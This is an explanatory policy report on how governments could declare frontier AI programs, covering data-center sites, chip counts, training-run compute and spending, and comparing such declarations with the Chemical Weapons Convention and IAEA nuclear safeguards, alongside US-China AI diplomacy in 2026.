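# What a state could declare to keep its frontier AI development visible

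## State AI programs, declarations and where diplomacy stands

Frontier AI development means building the most capable AI models. Private companies do most of it, but a government can also own, fund or direct such work, which makes it a state program no matter who carries it out. A declaration is a formal statement in which a state lists its own facilities, holdings or activities. Governments already exchange declarations about chemical plants and nuclear material. A similar declaration for AI would start with a pledge that the government runs no secret program to build the most advanced AI. The state would support the pledge by disclosing its data-center sites, AI chips, large training runs and spending, and the civilian agency in charge.

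A state with no secret AI program looks the same from outside as one that hides its program well. As an invented example, suppose a rival's intelligence service puts the chance of a hidden program at 20% and thinks it would have a 50% chance of spotting one. If it searches and finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of a hidden program to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If the service had been 90% sure of spotting a program, the same result would have lowered the chance to about 2%. How much an empty search reassures a rival therefore depends on how likely the search was to find a program if one existed. A promise not to run a secret program adds little, because a state running one would make the same promise. Declaring facts about sites and chips could add more, because a rival can compare them with its own observations.

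The worry about secret projects also appears in proposals far more ambitious than a declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt work towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and they make providing it a key aim of the treaty.

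### Training runs, chips and data centers

A current AI model consists mostly of parameters, hundreds of billions of numbers or more, which determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. It includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the parameters according to how well it did. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

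Ordinary computers are far too slow for this, so developers use specialized chips by the thousand and house them in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Chips differ in speed, and a plain count of them would mislead. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. No workload keeps a chip busy all the time, and the share of peak capacity that it actually uses is its utilization. The size of a run is then a product:

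FLOP = number of H100-equivalents × 989 trillion × utilization × seconds

As an example, a fictional state has 300,000 H100-equivalents at three sites, which hold 150,000, 120,000 and 30,000. At 40% utilization, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so the largest site performs about 5.1 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two models they placed near the frontier in late 2025. The largest site could perform either amount of computation within a day.

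The smallest site has a tenth of the state's capacity, but in 90 days it could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times the DeepSeek-R1 figure. If each H100-equivalent draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, compared with 450 for all three. A state could truthfully declare its two larger sites, omit the smallest, and still have enough computing capacity for a serious secret program.

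Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 30,000 chips for such a program would cost a little over $900 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Hiding that much spending would be hard, but not impossible, for a major power. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for users (inference), so a list of hardware shows what a state could do with its chips but not what it is doing with them.

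### How a declaration differs from a limit and from verification

A limit restricts what a state may build or do. If the fictional state accepted a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, it would have to shrink two of its three sites. Under a declaration, it could keep the site with 150,000 and report that number, and if it doubled the site next year, it would report 300,000. It could breach the declaration only by making a false entry or leaving one out.

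Verification means that others check whether a declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if its entries are true, for example if the first site really holds 150,000 chips, and complete if it omits nothing that should be declared, such as a fourth site. Completeness is much harder to establish, because an inspector who counts every chip at three sites learns nothing directly about a fourth. A state can also check on another from a distance with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means.

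A declaration without inspection is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces suspicion between states by sharing information, without limiting what they may build. This makes it easier to agree to than a treaty with caps, but also weaker. It would not slow AI development, but it could give other governments a stated baseline and a named official to ask about any discrepancy.

### The "Manhattan Project" recommendation

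In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive domains. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Private firms would have done much of the work under government direction, so a pledge covering only government-owned laboratories would have missed most of it.

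Congress does not appear to have created the program. The closest effort since then is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy project to build an AI platform for scientific research using the national laboratories' data and computers. President Trump ordered it in November 2025, and its backers also compared it to the Manhattan Project. Its goal is not to win a race to AGI, and the government announced it publicly. But the original Manhattan Project was secret, so a foreign government that hears the comparison has some reason to wonder what else is under way.

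### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

How useful a declaration is depends partly on where the danger lies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains two opposing views on this question.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have got. Kreps builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step to protect itself and another, unable to tell whether the step is defensive, assumes the worst and responds in kind. The first state then sees its fears confirmed. At some point striking early can look safer than falling behind. Kreps's historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States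 and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because there are no missiles to count. Progress takes the form of datasets, private code and computing clusters, and companies with their own timetables make much of it.

Kreps concludes that a quick and visible move to AGI would be safer than a slow and murky one. This conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that key governments and peer companies can observe indicators such as test results and the scale of training. Kreps names compute tracking, hardware audits and energy-use signatures as ways to provide these indicators, and a declaration would supply some of the same information. Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm crises by forecasting how rivals will react. That claim is much more speculative, but the case for declarations doesn't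 depend on it.

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, thinks the pace of AI development is the problem, because companies in a race cut corners. Brundage points out that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Brundage proposes rigorous safety and security standards that states adopt and verify globally. On this view, a declaration alone would not address the main danger. It might even make matters worse, because a government that had guessed its rival had 200,000 H100-equivalents may order more chips when it learns the number is 300,000.

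The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Events since then fit the shorter timetable better. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the UK's AI Security Institute (transcribed by Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. If so, the ambiguous period is already under way and may be short. That strengthens the case for making programs visible soon, but it also means a list that governments update once a year could be badly out of date for most of that year.

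Kreps concedes that the main obstacle is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may lose by it, and suggests proceeding in small, verifiable steps. Other contributors to the same volume are less hopeful. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that monitoring would reach deep into military and economic secrets. Karl Mueller lists concealing AGI facilities as one way a state might protect itself from preventive attack, and a state that declares its sites gives up some of that protection.

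### The closest published list of contents

Among published proposals, the staged plan by Scher and colleagues comes closest to listing what an AI declaration would contain. Their full treaty would ban large training runs and put chips under monitoring. They accept that the political will for this does not exist, so they also describe a gradual route towards it, starting with two stages that involve providing information.

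In the first stage, states make limited declarations. In the second, they make a confidential annual disclosure covering their AI systems, their hardware, and the locations and capacities of their sites. They also submit a notification, a report triggered by an event, before starting a training run above a certain size. A state needs both because a run could begin and end between two annual reports.

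These headings match three of the five kinds of fact behind the pledge: sites, chips and training runs. The civilian agency and the budget need other templates. A larger difference is in purpose. Scher and colleagues intend disclosure to prepare for a chip register, monitoring and eventually a halt, and a government that suspects this may refuse to disclose anything in order to avoid the halt. A pledge with no agreed next step would be easier to sign, but it would lack the inspectors who, in their plan, eventually check whether the early declarations were true.

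### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though more about accidents than programs. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He also spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's Commerce Ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

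Trump and Xi Jinping approved the plan in Washington later that week. The two governments' statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both include a dialogue about risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing calls it the AI dialogue, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Scher and colleagues use the word in a much narrower sense.

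Before the leaders met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

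The public result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Any separate session of the dialogue in November seems to have gone unreported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

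An incident channel does little to reveal hidden programs. It carries a message only when something has gone wrong and the sender chooses to report it, so a secret program that runs smoothly produces none. However, the channel does establish that the two governments can send each other official information about AI, and a declaration would need such a route.

Other governments have called for more. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a joint call that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued on 22 September. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with qualified outside experts involved, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states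 when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Such a body could in principle receive declarations too. But the United States and China, the two governments most worried by each other's programs, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India.

British Prime Minister Burnham wants to use his country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the Compact a wider reach than the September call had, but Trump's position in Shenzhen suggests that any global rule will meet resistance.

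As of early December 2026, no government appears to have pledged that it runs no secret frontier AI program and backed the pledge by declaring its sites, chips, training runs, spending and the agency in charge. The proposals made this autumn mostly concern how models behave, how companies test them and what governments do after an incident. A government could accept all of them without disclosing that it has a frontier program.

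## How the Chemical Weapons Convention has states declare facilities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans a whole class of weapon, so it goes much further than the AI pledge would. But to police the ban, its 193 member states also declare thousands of ordinary factories, most of them privately owned and breaking no rule. This makes it probably the best precedent for declaring company-owned data centers. Members send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs its own inspectors.

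### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Many dangerous chemicals have peaceful uses, so the treaty's negotiators could not simply ban a list of substances. Chlorine, for example, has killed people in war but also disinfects drinking water. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one (a precursor), as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

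Inspectors cannot see intentions, so they rely largely on whether the type and quantity of a chemical fit its stated purpose. A firm that says it needs a precursor for making ink should hold roughly as much as an ink maker uses. A chemical's intended purpose also affects whether a state has to declare it. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council told Syria to declare only the chlorine it did not intend for permitted purposes, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

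The convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals that its lists don't mention. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the lists did not include that family of chemicals, but having it as a weapon was already illegal. Factory managers use the lists to work out what to report, since they can look up a name and a tonnage but could hardly fill in a form for every substance that somebody might misuse.

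### The initial declaration

A state must submit its initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. It must declare whether it possesses chemical weapons, even if it has none, and failing to answer breaches the treaty. This requirement is the nearest equivalent to a pledge that a government runs no secret AI program.

A state that declares chemical weapons gives their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. It also lists every production plant it has had at any time since 1 January 1946, and any laboratory or test site it used mainly to develop the weapons. Inspectors then get immediate access to the weapons.

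The treaty allows for mistakes. A state that discovers more weapons after its initial declaration must report, secure and destroy them. Albania did so after finding about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in a forgotten bunker in 2002. An incomplete declaration is not always dishonest, so an AI declaration would also need a way for a government to correct its list without admitting to fraud.

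### Four tiers of chemicals

Separate rules cover civilian industry. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A fourth tier covers large plants that make other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons ingredients. *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), gives the inspection thresholds for the lower three tiers.

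| Tier | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | 100 grams for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent); amiton (a toxic pesticide); thiodiglycol (for inks and mustard gas) | 1 kg; 100 kg; 1 tonne | 10 kg; 1 tonne; 10 tonnes |
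| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol; malathion (a pesticide) | 200 tonnes per site; 30 tonnes of a chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical, has almost no peaceful use, so the threshold for declaring it is only 100 grams. Facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective research must declare even smaller amounts, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War, but plastics makers now use it in enormous quantities, so a 100-gram threshold for it would overwhelm the OPCW with declarations.

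A site must report under Schedule 2 if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next year, so a site that pauses for a year must still report. Schedule 2 declarations cover sites that produce, process or use the listed chemicals, while Schedule 3 declarations cover only production.

The inspection threshold is usually about ten times the declaration threshold, so many firms file declarations that no inspector will check on site. The thresholds apply to each site, so a company that made 190 tonnes of phosgene at each of five sites would face no routine Schedule 3 inspection at any of them, despite making 950 tonnes in total. It would still have to declare all five, so the OPCW would know that they exist.

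### A forecast in autumn and a report in spring

For each year, factories in the three schedules first report what they plan to do and later report what they did. For 2027, forecasts were due in early October 2026 for Schedule 1 facilities and in early November for Schedules 2 and 3. Reports of actual activity are due by the end of March 2028. If a Schedule 2 or 3 plant plans an activity that was not in its forecast, the state must declare it at least five days before it begins.

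Plants in the bottom tier make no forecast. According to NACWC, they declare once and then report any changes each year.

This calendar suits an industry that builds plants over years and runs them for decades. But the OPCW may not learn how much a factory made in January 2027 until 14 months later. The five-day rule partly makes up for this delay, since states must report a change of plan before the work starts. Notifications of AI training runs would serve the same purpose.

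States also report national totals. The treaty's detailed rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, require each government to declare how much of every Schedule 2 chemical its country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with trade figures for each partner country. In principle, the trade figures can be checked against each other, because one state's exports should match another's imports.

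In practice, the import and export figures that states declare often don't match. The World Trade Organization attributes this partly to the lack of agreed definitions of "import" and "export", without which two honest governments can easily report conflicting figures. In 2008, eleven years after the treaty took effect, its members agreed on definitions based on the physical movement of goods.

### What a plant entry contains

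Consider an invented factory that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink. Its Schedule 2 entry would give:

- the name of the site, its owner and its address, down to the building that houses the plant
- the plant's main activities, and whether it makes only this chemical or several
- its production capacity
- the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number
- the amount it made last year, and the amount it expects to make next year and when
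- what happens to the chemical, such as use on site, sale at home or export

Capacity matters because it shows how much the plant could make. If the plant could make 400 tonnes but reports 40, an inspector would ask what the rest of the capacity is for. An inspector would ask the same about an AI site with far more chips than its declared work requires.

Schedule 2 plants report exact amounts, but those in the lower tiers may use ranges. For Schedule 3, the ranges are 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and anything above that. A plant that makes 12,000 tonnes of phosgene declares the same range as one that makes 90,000. Exact figures could help competitors work out a firm's market share or costs. The OPCW mostly needs to know whether a plant has passed an inspection threshold, and the ranges still show this because they start and break at those thresholds.

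### How governments get the data from private firms

Companies have no direct duty to the OPCW. Each member state must have a national authority to deal with the OPCW on its behalf. An Indian bill, on the legal database Indian Kanoon, makes this authority responsible for collecting data, checking that it is accurate and complete, arranging inspections and protecting confidential information. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) gives all governments the same guidance on how to report.

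The system depends on domestic law, because firms can refuse a request that isn't legally binding. In the United States, reporting duties extend to companies and individuals, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, and firms send their forms to the Commerce Department. The US industry declaration was about three years late. It was due at the end of May 1997, because the US had joined in time for the treaty's start that April. But Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, the department issued its regulations at the end of 1999, and the declaration followed in 2000. The United States had been one of the treaty's main architects, so the delay is better explained by the difficulty of the task than by bad faith.

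### The Confidentiality Annex

Firms would resist the system if their trade secrets leaked, and the treaty devotes an annex to preventing this. A state decides which of its information is confidential, and the OPCW restricts access to staff who need it. Where possible, the OPCW stores data in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If a leak happens, the Director-General must investigate, and a special commission can hear disputes between a state and the organization. However, the OPCW accepts no liability for a leak by its staff.

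Other member governments can obtain much of the declared information, though the public cannot. A chemical firm mainly worries about commercial rivals, but with AI, the foreign government that receives the declaration may itself be the rival. Rules binding the staff of an OPCW-style body would not help with that. Before agreeing to a declaration form, a state would have to decide what it is willing to let its competitors know.

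### Routine inspections

Routine inspections check that a plant's activities match its declaration and that the plant is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors give Schedule 2 sites at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. For sites handling Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, they give five days' notice and normally stay for one day.

The treaty also caps inspections of the bottom two tiers combined at 20 a year per state, or three plus 5% of the state's declared sites in those tiers if that is fewer. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20 inspections a year, so an average site would be inspected at most once every 50 years. For many years, about 80 countries have had a combined total of around 5,000 declared industrial facilities, most of them in the bottom tier. The OPCW normally aims for about 240 industry inspections a year. That gives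 firms some reason to declare honestly, but most declarations go unchecked in any given year.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To reach undeclared ones, the treaty gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival.

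Even during an inspection, a state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through what the treaty calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

As far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. States have fairly good reasons to hesitate. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. The treaty also gives states the gentler option of asking another state for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It is hard to tell whether the threat of a challenge has deterred cheating, because nearly 30 years without a request could mean that the threat worked very well or that governments thought it useless. After so long, the first request would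 look like an extraordinary accusation, which probably makes governments even less willing to make it.

### Syria's declaration

The treaty has an excellent record on declared weapons. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023. The treaty's record on undeclared weapons is much worse, above all in Syria.

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It joined under Russian and American pressure and the threat of air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government then gave inspectors a list of chemicals and facilities. States destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction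 of all 27 declared production facilities.

But inspectors found contradictions in the declaration almost from the start, and the government had amended it at least 17 times by 2021. That year the members suspended Syria's voting rights. By May 2026, Syria had resolved only seven of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised, and the OPCW still could not call the declaration "accurate and complete". By comparing documents, samples and interviews for years, inspectors had established that the list was wrong, but not where the missing weapons were.

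Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others. If Syria should have declared all of them, its original list covered only about a fifth of the program's locations, though the true share may well be higher. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of the locations by late May 2026 and thought that Syria may have been required to declare at least four of them. By March the organization had started a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, according to OPCW (2026).

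The largest finds came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with sarin precursors and mixing equipment. According to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. At the same meeting, Syria's delegate said his government had supported 32 site visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

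Abdulghany, who writes for a Syrian human rights group, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW has been more cautious, and Russia's delegate urged the Security Council to wait for careful verification. Still, Assad's officials faced pointed questions for more than a decade without declaring dozens of bombs and rockets, so an innocent oversight like Albania's seems very unlikely.

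Syria has since added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August, according to the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In early November inspectors identified more suspected equipment. Some evidence may be permanently lost, because Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that the country will ever have a fully accurate declaration, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

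The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, although by late May Syria had not completed any of the required measures. The original rule required Syria to resolve every outstanding issue first, but in November 2025 the members allowed the Executive Council to take account of progress. This seems sensible, because a government that inherits a false declaration has little reason to correct it if it gains nothing until the declaration is perfect.

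### What carries over to AI

Sorting sites by risk should work for AI too. A government could ask for a name and address from an ordinary cloud data center and much more from a site that trains the largest models. Private companies could report to a national authority, which would check and combine the entries, so firms would never have to deal with a foreign government. The American delay suggests that a state should pass the necessary law before making the pledge. A three-year wait for the first list would matter more in AI than in chemistry, because by then the list would cover a different generation of chips and models.

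Ranges need more care, because wide ones can hide growth that would worry a rival. If states reported chips in bands that each span a factor of ten, the fictional state's sites with 120,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents would both fall between 100,000 and 1 million. Either site could then grow to 900,000 without changing its entry. Narrower bands would show more of this growth, but they would also reveal more to competitors.

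Managed access also suits AI poorly. In a chemical plant, much of the evidence is in pipes, tanks and soil, and traces can last for years. Inspectors in Syria detected a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. In a data center, the evidence of what the chips have been doing is mostly on the computers, so a state could hide it from inspectors by logging the computers off.

The general purpose criterion carries over to AI only in part. A state could declare what a site is for, but the number of chips there would be a much weaker test of that purpose than the quantity of a chemical is. An ink maker needs a fairly predictable amount of thiodiglycol, whereas a company serving AI models to the public could plausibly use almost any number of chips. A large site is therefore poor evidence of a secret training program.

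The most fundamental difference is that chemicals have fixed formulas. Sarin is as toxic today as it was in 1997, and nuclear safeguards can likewise rely on physical quantities that barely change. But a given amount of computing achieves more each year as developers find better training methods. If, for example, those methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a training run just below the threshold would produce what had once taken eight times as much computing.

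The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, change too slowly to keep up with frontier AI development. Its members first changed them in 2020, 23 years after the treaty took effect, when they added the Novichok agents. Even the fast procedure for changing them can take about a year when nobody objects. The Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, states then have 90 days to object, and the change takes effect 180 days later. An AI declaration would need thresholds that change on a fixed timetable, without a new negotiation each time.

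## What states declare about nuclear material, weapons and sites

Nuclear declarations take more forms than chemical ones. Some go to international inspectors, some go only to a rival government, and some are public. Several cover weapons that the declaring state intends to keep. In that respect they are closer to an AI pledge than chemical declarations are, because a state would keep using the data centers it declared.

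### Material accounts and the significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest of these systems. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty's other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

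For each reactor or plant, the government files design information, which describes the layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, and how the material moves through the building. Inspectors use it to decide where to measure. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, governments once had to send preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility, so a state could spend years building an enrichment plant, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material, without telling the IAEA. In 1992 the IAEA's board moved the deadline to when a government decides to build.

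Iran accepted the new deadline only in 2003, after an opposition group had exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2007 it announced a return to the old deadline. Two years later it admitted to a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, days before American, British and French leaders exposed it. Declarations of data centers would also need a deadline, and switching on the chips would be too late, because a state could build the whole site before having to declare it.

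The government also keeps a running account of its nuclear material. It starts with an initial report, files changes monthly and reports the result of a physical count, usually once a year. The gap between the books and the count is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

At an ordinary power reactor, MUF should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that staff can count. Material is much harder to account for at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The plutonium flows through pipes and tanks in liquid form, and every measurement has some error. The glossary puts the expected uncertainty for such a plant at about 1% (one standard deviation).

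Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. The books show 600 kg, so if the staff measure only 570 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. That is well within normal error, because a measurement error of 1% on 8,000 kg gives a standard deviation of 80 kg. Yet 30 kg is nearly four times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out somebody making a bomb. The theft of 8 kg would shift the result by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

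Even honest operators end up with large gaps between the material they expect to have and the material they measure. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had separated 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than it should have, and later recalculated the gap as 59 kg. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported, in a history of American plutonium, that the books exceeded the physical inventory by 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities.

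How often inspectors need to check depends partly on how fast a state could turn its material into bomb parts. The glossary's estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The same reasoning would apply to AI, where a training run can begin and end between two yearly reports.

The system makes a large exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states. Under voluntary offers, each lists some civilian facilities, and the IAEA picks which to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for these five states cover only the selected facilities. The United States and China, which worry most about each other's AI programs, are both in this group, so neither has ever had to account to the IAEA for all its nuclear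 material.

The IAEA long excused states with very little nuclear material from an initial report and from inspections, though it had little means of checking that their holdings were small. In 2005 its board recognized the exemption as a weakness and changed the standard text for such states.

### Correct and complete

Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program, partly in buildings next to ones they had been visiting for years. The agency concluded that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. In 1993 it began a program to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which has been the standard ever since.

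Two early cases tested the new standard. In its initial report in 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples pointed to several rounds of reprocessing, so the report was incorrect. Satellite photographs suggested that North Korea was hiding waste sites, so the report was probably incomplete too. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to visit the sites.

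South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 with a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors used years of operating records to work out how much its plants should have produced, and compared that with the declared stock. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six bombs and taken them apart, and the IAEA checked that account too. Inspectors had good technical methods in both countries, but only South Africa opened its archives, and that cooperation explains most of the difference between the two cases.

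### What the Additional Protocol adds

Checking that a state's declarations were complete required more information than the original agreements provided. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), that states can add to their safeguards agreements. By the end of June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

Article 2 of the protocol lists what a state must declare. Most of it is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, with updates by 15 May each year. States report exports of specialized nuclear equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. A state with no such exports still has to file a form marked "Nothing to declare", so if an export later comes to light, the government has made a false statement and cannot call the omission a paperwork oversight.

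Three of the headings would clearly be useful for AI declarations. One covers research that involves no nuclear material. Engineers can develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it, so material accounts would miss the work. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggest that a state should declare a research project if its success would have a direct application and that application would help develop enrichment, reprocessing, reactors or another listed process. The declaration should give the project's location, aims and progress. Basic science is exempt.

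The duty covers research that is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. This wording would suit an AI pledge well because it covers a private company working under a government contract. For purely private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or some kinds of waste processing.

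A state must also describe the size and use of every building on a nuclear site and provide a map. In the guidelines' example, an imaginary country called Ruritania declares a research center's cafeteria, visitor center and four security gates. The entries refer to one another. Building RA-18 houses enrichment research, and a government agency leases about a third of it. A separate entry describes the agency's laser project there. The next update reports that the agency's work has expanded and that it now leases half the building. An analyst can check whether the leased space fits the project.

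Ruritania also excludes three buildings that used to be inside the site boundary. It explains that it has sold them to private companies and that the new owners are willing to meet the inspectors. If states did not have to explain such changes, they could hide a building by redrawing the boundary, whether at a nuclear site or on a data-center campus.

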